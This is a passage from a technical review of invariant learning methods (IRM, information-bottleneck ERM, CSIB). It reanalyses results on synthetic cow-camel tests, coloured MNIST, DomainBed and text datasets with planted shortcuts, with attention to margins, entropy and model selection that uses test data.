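| Noisy shape | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Same, scrambled | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Large shape | 0.16 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.01 |
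| Same, scrambled | 0.17 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.01 / 0.11 |

Both predictions hold here. On the perfect cow-camel data, where the shape has the smaller margin, ERM and IRM have exactly the same errors as a classifier that uses only the background. On the other two datasets, where the shape has the higher entropy, IB-ERM has an error of 0.50 in all twelve cases. ERM without the bottleneck has an error below 0.2 on the large-shape data, so the bottleneck clearly makes the results worse there.

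On the noisy-shape data, IB-IRM's error falls from 0.46 with one environment to 0.30 with six, which is somewhat better than the failure theorem might suggest. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the optimal solutions under the 0-1 loss and exact entropy, while the experiments use the logistic loss and variance in place of entropy.

Many of the averages come from runs with very different results. Deng and Jia used five random seeds, and ERM's error on the noisy-shape data with three environments was 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Four runs with an error of 0.50 and one with an error of 0 would give exactly these figures. CSIB's error of 0.10 on the scrambled version also has a standard deviation of 0.20, which fits one failure in five runs.

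### Why the bottleneck only halves the error

Ahuja and colleagues found that IB-ERM had an error of 0.00 on the cow-camel test with 1% to 5% exceptions. Deng and Jia found an error of 0.22 on the perfect cow-camel data, which has no exceptions. They attribute non-zero errors in some of their experiments to using variance in place of entropy, but the lack of exceptions is enough to explain this error.

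When the background always agrees with the label, the five shape measurements and five background measurements are, after correcting for scale, ten equally good noisy measurements of the same thing. Averaging all ten gives a steadier score than averaging only the five shape measurements, so the variance penalty favours using both features equally. A penalty on the true entropy would too, because among scores of the same average size, the steadier one has lower differential entropy.

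At test time, such a classifier is right whenever the shuffled background matches the animal. When it doesn't match, the two halves of the score cancel and the prediction is no better than chance. The classifier's error is therefore half that of one that uses only the background. With three environments, this gives 0.22, which is what Deng and Jia measured.

Exceptions break the tie because the equal mixture gives them scores near zero. If 3% of pictures are exceptions and the noise variance is 0.1 times a feature's squared size, then under a quadratic approximation of the objective, the background contributes about one eighth of the score, too little to change the predictions.

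The same mixture explains why CSIB has the same error as IB-ERM on these data. CSIB stops after one round because altering a direction that contains both the shape and the background changes the animal. Deng and Jia say that the first round extracts the invariant features in this case, but an error of 0.22 shows that the classifier still uses the background.

### Did the datasets really vary the margin?

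The datasets vary the scale of the features more clearly than their margins, because a margin depends on the nearest data point. In the noisy-shape data with a shift of 3, half of the animals form groups centred $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ from the boundary, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 pictures per environment, the nearest animal is about 0.8 from the boundary, while the backgrounds are all about $5\sqrt{5} \approx 11.2$ away. The shape margin is therefore much smaller than the background margin, although typical shape and background values have similar sizes.

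In the large-shape data, the typical animal is 22 from the boundary, but the standard deviation is 10, so some animals come very close to it. The nearest of 10,000 would be at most a few hundredths away. The background's margin is usually larger, at $(1 - w)\sqrt{5}$, where $w$ is the largest random shift in the training environments and lies between 0 and 1. Under the nearest-point definition, the shape therefore usually has the smaller margin in all three datasets.

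ERM nevertheless does much better on the large-shape data than on the other two datasets, which we would not expect if the nearest point decided the outcome. Scale explains this better, because large values change the score quickly in a limited number of steps, even if a few points lie close to the boundary. An error of 0.18 means that the classifier follows the background instead of the shape for about 36% of the animals whose background no longer matches them, mostly those nearest to the boundary.

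The experiments did not vary entropy separately from scale either, at least in the perfect cow-camel data, where the shape and background numbers have the same distribution except that one is 100 times smaller. This factor accounts for their entire difference in differential entropy, which is $5 \log_2 100 \approx 33$ bits. A classifier can undo the scaling with larger weights, and both features then give equally varied scores. The noisy-shape and large-shape data test the entropy prediction better, because their shape feature varies more than the background even relative to its size.

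### Scrambling should not matter

Scrambling a dataset rotates its inputs, which preserves distances and differential entropies. Plain gradient descent from zero weights also follows the same path in rotated coordinates. Margin and entropy therefore cannot explain a difference in error between a dataset and its scrambled version. Yet on the perfect cow-camel data with three environments, IB-ERM's error is 0.22 without scrambling and 0.41 with it.

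The optimiser, Adam, is a likely cause. Its separate steps for each weight compensate for the shape's small scale when each input number describes either the shape or the background. After scrambling, each number mixes the two, so Adam can no longer treat them differently. This would also explain why ERM slightly outperforms a background-only classifier on the original cow-camel test but not on the scrambled version.

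This explanation doesn't cover every difference. With three environments, IRM's error after scrambling is 0.37 instead of 0.50 on the noisy-shape data, and 0.08 instead of 0.21 on the large-shape data. With so few seeds and settings, some of this may be due to chance.

### More hyperparameter settings

For the results above, Deng and Jia tried three hyperparameter settings per method. In an appendix, they tried ten, and IRM's error on the noisy-shape data fell from 0.50 to 0.00. The theorem that IRM fails when the background separates the classes still allows optimal solutions that use the shape, and training evidently found one under at least one of the ten settings. The error of 0.50, which seemed to confirm the theorem, therefore reflects both the method and the small number of settings tried.

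The improvement was possible only because Deng and Jia selected their models using 20 samples from the test distribution, whereas Ahuja and colleagues used held-out data from the training environments. On the noisy-shape data, a classifier that uses the background and one that uses the shape both make almost no training errors, so training data would hardly help to distinguish them. Twenty test samples are enough, because a classifier with an error of 0.50 has about a one-in-a-million chance of labelling all 20 correctly.

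Because the successful run was picked using test labels, IRM's error of 0.00 does not show that IRM solves the problem without them. Selecting on test data makes IB-ERM's failure, an error of 0.50, more convincing, because it would almost certainly have found a good classifier if any of the settings had produced one. Small differences between methods mean little, since an error rate near 0.2 estimated from 20 samples has a standard error of 0.09.

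The test samples also make the comparison with CSIB harder to interpret. In some of the twenty labelled test samples, the shape and the background don't match, so these samples provide the same kind of information as a person's answers about altered examples. All the methods compared therefore had some access to information missing from the training data, though only CSIB used it during training.

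### IRM with one environment

With only one environment, every classifier that minimises the loss in that environment satisfies IRM's constraint, so the exact IRM problem is the same as ERM. However, IRMv1 still adds its penalty.

Deng and Jia's errors for IRM with one environment therefore don't measure invariance, but they are a useful baseline. On the scrambled noisy-shape data, IRM has an error of 0.31 with one environment, compared with 0.50 for ERM. Its error is 0.37 with three environments and 0.35 with six. IRM's whole advantage over ERM on this dataset is already present with one environment, when there is nothing to be invariant across, so it must come from the penalty's effect on training or from the choice of settings.

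On the scrambled large-shape data, IRM's error falls from 0.09 with one environment to 0.05 with six, while ERM's error is 0.17 and 0.18, respectively. Comparing environments may help a little here, but most of the gap between IRM and ERM again exists with one environment.

Testing CSIB on one environment is fair, and its error of 0.00 on the noisy-shape data supports Deng and Jia's claim that a single environment is enough.

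### An extra layer that adds nothing

Deng and Jia added a second linear layer to the model for the cow-camel data with imperfect correlation, where some training animals stand on the wrong background. ERM's error fell from about 0.5 to 0.00, even though two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single one can, since $v \cdot (Wx) = (W^\top v) \cdot x$.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. When the background is right 97% of the time, ERM under the logistic loss labels the exceptions correctly once the shape contributes more than about 2.1 to the score. The five shape values of 0.01 then need weights of about 42 each. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam in its simplest form moves each weight by 0.001 per step, so a single layer needs 42,000 steps. With two layers, the effective weight is the product of two trained weights, so each needs to reach only 6.5. That takes 6,500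 steps, or fewer if several units in the middle layer contribute. A training run of 10,000 steps would therefore be long enough for two layers but too short for one.

Weight decay, if used, increases the difference. The five weights of 42 have a sum of squares of about 8,800 in a single layer. The same classifier needs only about 190 when spread over two layers, so weight decay penalises it much less.

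This result weakens the view that ERM fails the cow-camel test because its objective can't distinguish the shape from the background. The extra layer doesn't change the data, the margins or the set of classifiers that the model can represent. As in the earlier calculation, ERM failed because it learned too slowly. IB-ERM's advantage on the test may also come largely from faster learning, in line with the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues on learning time.

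The failure theorem still holds, since it concerns data where the background separates the classes. On such data, an extra layer could at most lead training to select the right feature by chance.

### Later uses of the tests

Other researchers have also found that results on the unit tests depend on tuning. In *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo showed that established algorithms could solve one of the problems with a better hyperparameter search. On the revised set of tests they proposed, the best method was AND-mask, which updates the model only in directions where the gradients from most environments have the same sign. AND-mask had failed most of the original tests.

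Studies also disagree about IGA, a method that penalises differences between the environments' gradients. Aubin and colleagues found it no better than ERM, except on the unscrambled cow-camel test, where it improved greatly with more environments. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) reports that IGA was competitive with IRM, ERM and AND-mask on the cow-camel and moving-background tests, including the scrambled versions.

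*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) used the tests to evaluate a method that does not use the IRM penalty. The method computes the average input of one class in each environment and finds the directions in which these averages differ least. It then trains an ordinary classifier on those directions alone. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this finds the optimal invariant predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions, the same number that IRM needs. A second version uses covariances instead of averages and needs only two environments, provided that their spurious features differ in variance. Both versions did better than IRM on the synthetic tests.

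On the cow-camel test, the average background value of cows is 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 in the three environments, while their average shape value is always 0.01. The first version can therefore detect that the background is unstable. The shape's small scale slows ERM down but helps here, because sampling noise moves the shape's averages 100 times less than the background's. On the perfect cow-camel data, the average background value is 1 in every environment, so the averages contain no evidence against the background. Any success in finding the shape would come from its small scale.

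## Results on image and text data

In the synthetic tests, researchers set the scale and spread of each feature. They can't do this with photographs or texts, but they can add a spurious cue of known strength. The best-known example is coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the class.

### Two versions of coloured MNIST

In the original version, by Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flip the labels of a random 25% of images, then colour each image according to the resulting label. The colour disagrees with this label in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test. Because the colour follows the label after the flips, it carries information about the label that the digit lacks, so the digits are only partially informative.

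Ahuja and colleagues also used a version with clean labels, in which the digits are fully informative about the label. It has ten classes, one per digit, each with its own colour. In the first training environment, every digit has the colour of its class. In the second, 10% of digits have a random colour, and at test time all digits do. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The oracle is a model trained on images whose colour is unrelated to the label.

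| Method | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3 | 16.8 |
| IRM | 61.5 | 67.0 |
| IB-ERM | 71.8 | 50.2 |
| IB-IRM | 71.8 | 67.7 |
| Oracle | 99.0 | 70.4 |

The results differ between noisy and clean labels as the theory predicts. With noisy labels, a classifier that identifies every digit correctly gets 75% accuracy, and one that follows the colour gets 10%. ERM scores close to 10%, while IRM scores close to the oracle. Adding the bottleneck to IRM improves accuracy by less than a percentage point. With clean labels, the invariance penalty has almost no effect, and the bottleneck accounts for the whole improvement.

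IB-ERM's 50.2% on the noisy version is probably a failure rather than a partial success. There are two classes, so a classifier that ignores the image also gets about 50%, and IB-ERM's accuracy hardly varied over thirty trials. The 25 penalty strengths were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 18,000, so all but the lowest were above 700. Penalties that strong may have suppressed the digit along with the colour.

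The result with clean labels is also less successful than it looks from the ranking, because IB-ERM closes only 30% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. Ahuja and colleagues describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle on tasks with fully informative features, which is true of the cow-camel test but not here.

ERM's error of 40% also does not illustrate the theorem about ambiguous solutions. The second training environment has about 2,000 randomly coloured images, or about 20 for each of the 100 pairs of digit and colour. If we treat digit and colour as the features, every combination in the test data also occurs in training, and in theory ERM and IRM both succeed in that case. Slow learning is a more likely cause of the error. Training lasted 2,000 steps of 128 images, about six passes through the data, and few of those images had a colour other than the one usually paired with their digit.

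### Choosing a model without test data

IRM's 67.0% on the noisy version depends on how Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty strength. They used 2,500 labelled images from the test environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues had also tuned on test data. When they chose with held-out images from the training environments instead, every method fell below 20%:

| Method | Tuned on test environment | Tuned on training environments |
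|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 16.5 |
| IB-ERM | 50.2 | 17.7 |
| IB-IRM | 67.7 | 18.4 |

In the training environments, the colour gives the right label for 85% of images on average and the digit for 75%. A classifier that uses colour therefore scores higher than one that uses the digit on a held-out set from these environments, however large the set is. Choosing a model by its accuracy on such a set is a form of ERM, and it can undo the effect of the invariance penalty.

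With clean labels, the same procedure ranks the classifiers correctly, because a perfect digit classifier is right on all held-out images and a colour classifier on about 95%. Tuning on test data instead barely changes the results, with ERM getting 61.3% and IB-ERM 71.7%. Ordinary model selection is reliable when the invariant features are fully informative, but it favours the spurious cue in the case IRM was designed for.

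Deng and Jia ran the noisy version with 10,000 images per environment. They tuned the methods as in their synthetic tests, with few settings and 20 test images. ERM and IB-ERM both reached 9.9% accuracy, IRM 20.4%, IB-IRM 43.8% and CSIB 60.0%. IRM scored 47 points lower than in the other experiment, although colour and label are linked equally strongly in both. As in the synthetic tests, a low score may reflect the tuning as much as the method.

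Only CSIB, which also learned from a person's labels for altered images, did better than chance. The oracle's 84.7% in this experiment isn't comparable with the earlier oracle's result, because Deng and Jia trained and tested this one in the same environment. It could therefore use the colour, which by itself gives 85% on the pooled training data.

An average over test environments can hide this kind of failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on coloured MNIST when the held-out environment has the usual link between colour and label, and fail when the link is reversed. Adding another environment with a weaker form of the usual link left these methods' worst accuracy far below their median, while adding one with a reversed link brought the two close together.

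### Coloured backgrounds and wildlife cameras

Ahuja and colleagues tested models on two photo datasets in which they expected the invariant features to be fully informative. The first has ten object classes from the COCO photo collection. Each class has its own background colour, which appears in 80% of its training images, while the test images have background colours absent from training. The second, Terra Incognita, contains wildlife camera photos from Beery and colleagues. The models were trained on photos from three camera locations and tested on photos from a fourth, L100.

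| Method | COCO | Terra Incognita, L100 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.7 | 49.8 |
| IRM | 18.5 | 54.6 |
| IB-ERM | 31.7 | 56.4 |
| IB-IRM | 25.1 | 54.1 |

COCO comes closer than coloured MNIST to the case where the theorem gives no guarantee for ERM or IRM, because its test backgrounds are new. The bottleneck helps there, as predicted. However, Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the methods on COCO and gave both penalties a weight of 1. IRM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points over four runs, so its lower average is only weak evidence that it performs worse than ERM. Ahuja and colleagues also report no oracle accuracy, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining error comes from the backgrounds.

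IB-ERM's advantage over ERM on Terra Incognita shrinks when the results are averaged over all four test locations. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of both methods. At L100, IB-ERM reached 56.5% and ERM 52.4%, but over the four locations they averaged 50.3% and 49.0%, and ERM was ahead at one location. ERM was also ahead on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, by 67.1% to 65.6%. The average gain of about one point on Terra Incognita is weak evidence that the bottleneck removes backgrounds from real photographs.

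### DomainBed and well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped propose IRM, asked in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* whether methods for unseen environments beat ERM when every method gets the same network, data and tuning effort. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, held out one environment at a time for testing, and tried 20 random settings per method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM matched or beat the best previously published results.

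The expanded 2021 version compared fourteen methods, including IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, and that no improvement was statistically significant. One reason is that most of the methods become ERM when their penalty is zero, so tuning can usually recover ERM's performance. Another is that the strong pretrained network raised ERM above earlier published baselines.

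Choosing ERM's settings with test data raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, more than any method gained over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without test data. IRM's results on noisy coloured digits are a clear example of the problem.

DomainBed is a weaker test of IRM than it may seem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that only coloured MNIST changes the relation between image and label. In the other six datasets, the environments differ in style, viewpoint or location, but probably not in which features determine the label. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise classes these datasets as tests of new environments rather than of spurious correlations, and describes coloured MNIST as too simple to represent real backgrounds.

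A method can also fail on new environments for reasons that have little to do with invariance. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes four failures: the model underfits the training data, its features do not separate the test classes, its training and test features are misaligned, or its classifier is not invariant. The IRM constraint addresses the last most directly. On a dataset where the other three cause most of the errors, IRM could work as designed and still not beat ERM.

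IRM's position on these benchmarks has not improved since. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the following accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with settings chosen on training environments:

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
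| IRM | 81.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| SAGM, a newer method | 86.4 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 61.9 |

ERM is no longer the best method in the comparison, but it is within about two points of the best. Plain ERM with a different network, the vision transformer DeiT-S, also averages 61.9%. IRM is 7.6 points behind ERM on average and 8.5 points behind on Terra Incognita, although it led at the single location L100 in the earlier experiment.

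With better pretrained features, results on easy datasets differ even less between training objectives. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on PACS using features from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. ERM on the pooled environments averaged 95.0% with one version of CLIP and 96.7% with another. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compared training objectives for fine-tuned networks on PACS. With the photographs held out, ERM reached 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The training objective hardly matters here because the pretraining images resemble these photographs. With a frozen network, that paper's own method still gained 2 to 4 points on average across three datasets, mainly on the stylised pictures and on VLCS, a collection of four photo datasets.

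*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends such comparisons to models with several kinds of input, and still starts from the premise that tuned ERM is strong.

### Planted shortcuts in text

IRM does much better on text when researchers design the environments to expose a particular shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. They froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its output, so ERM and IRM had the same features and the same weights to train. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance.

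They created shortcuts in three ways:

- Label-generated: a word such as "moon" or "sun" appears before common words like "the" throughout the text. It agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never at test. Before inserting the words, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misrepresents this variable in 1% and 10% of training texts, and in all test texts.
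- Selection: the researchers insert nothing but keep mostly texts in which an existing property matches the label, such as long romances and short thrillers. The matching share is 70% and 90% in training and zero at test.

The first number in each cell is ERM's test accuracy (%) and the second is IRM's.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
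| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM reduced the reliance on all three kinds of shortcut, with gains of 7 to 58 points. On data from the training environments, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM, as expected when a model drops a useful cue. IRM often helped even when the shortcut's strength differed only slightly between environments, and it helped more when the difference was larger.

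The evidence for confounding is less secure. In an appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues compare four penalty strengths at four levels of label noise, averaging over shortcut strengths. For confounding, ERM beats every version of IRM in all twelve combinations of dataset and noise level, and its lead over the best version is 1 to 3 points. This contradicts their statement that IRM was consistently better, though differences in shortcut strength may explain the discrepancy.

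They also chose the penalty strength by accuracy on texts with the reversed shortcut. Choosing by accuracy in the training environments would have favoured ERM in all nine cases, as with noisy coloured digits. But the exact choice mattered less here. For the other two kinds of shortcut, all four penalty strengths beat ERM in 23 of 24 combinations.

The exception is news topics with a label-generated shortcut and no label noise, where ERM reached 80.7% accuracy and IRM 73.3% at the strength used in the main experiments. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. The words of a news article nearly determine its topic, so without noise this task is close to the fully informative case, where IRM has little benefit. Noise makes the shortcut more informative than the article, so the invariance penalty is needed.

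The frozen encoder probably also helps IRM. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can't perfectly fit 70,000 or more texts with noisy labels, so its scores stay finite and the penalty does not vanish, unlike in the experiments of Wald and colleagues, where the models fit every training example. The large fine-tuned networks in DomainBed are closer to those models. This could explain part of why the two sets of results differ, although the datasets are too different to be sure.

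### Gender and actor names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested cues with meaning, using short biographies to distinguish between two professions, one with more men and one with more women. The person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test set. The biographies and their hints about gender are real, but the researchers resampled the data to set these proportions and flipped a quarter of the training labels.

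Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM, and accuracy improved on every pair. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

In another experiment, Morgan Freeman's name was inserted mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. ERM classified 87.0% of test reviews correctly when the name matched the sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. IRM with a strong penalty narrowed the gap, scoring 72.6% and 67.1%, but its accuracy on reviews without an inserted name was 71.6%, compared with ERM's 75.9%.

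The strong penalty also overcorrected. Inserting Sandler's name into positive reviews raised accuracy by 5 points, so the classifier had begun to treat the name as a sign of a good film. A penalty a tenth as strong avoided this and improved accuracy over all test reviews from 73.9% to 74.5%. However, it left most of the reliance on names in place. Names carry associations from pretraining, and a single penalty strength may remove these associations at different rates for the two classes.

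Results with natural environments are less favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM on the real-world shifts of the WILDS benchmark. Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It helped little when text genres served as environments, but more when they built the environments around a known bias. Someone who knows the bias well enough to build such environments could often use other remedies too, such as reweighting the examples that contradict it.

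### Margin and entropy in deep features

These experiments provide little evidence about margins. With noisy labels, ERM relies on the colour or the inserted word because it predicts the training labels better than the invariant feature does, and ERM would do so whatever the scale of the features. Testing the margin account requires data in which the invariant feature predicts the labels at least as well as the shortcut. Coloured MNIST with clean labels meets this condition, but nobody controlled the scale of colour and shape in the network's internal features. The network also used batch normalisation, which rescales those features during training, so a colour's brightness in the image is a poor guide to its scale inside the network.

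It is just as hard to say whether the digit or the colour has the higher entropy, because the answer depends on the representation. With clean labels, the ten digit classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits. Keeping the colour as well adds about 0.4 bits on the pooled training data, so a bottleneck at this level should drop the colour. But if the invariant feature is the full shape of the digit, it has the higher entropy, because handwriting varies far more than ten fixed colours do, and a bottleneck could favour the colour. IB-ERM's gain of 11.5 points fits the digit-class description better, but Ahuja and colleagues penalised the variance of a layer with 256 features and did not measure its entropy.

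The biography experiment comes closest to measuring how well separated the classes are. Grunenwald and colleagues averaged DistilBERT's features over up to 300 biographies per profession and computed the distance between the averages of two professions. ERM's test accuracy was 28.3% on the five similar pairs and 58.4% on the five dissimilar pairs. IRM's accuracy was 44 points higher than ERM's on the similar pairs and 27 points higher on the dissimilar pairs. ERM thus relied more on gender when the professions were harder to tell apart, as a margin account would suggest.

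However, the distance between two averages is not a margin, because it ignores how widely the biographies spread around each average. It also does not measure how easily the classifier can detect gender. Distance did not predict the results for individual pairs either. ERM had an accuracy of 52.7% on rappers and nurses, the most distant pair, but 74.9% on DJs and paralegals.

Frozen features would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train on clean labels, measure how well a linear classifier separates the professions and the genders, and then scale the direction that encodes gender up or down without changing any text or label. If the scale of a feature drives how much ERM relies on it, ERM should rely more on gender when that direction is scaled up and less when it is scaled down.
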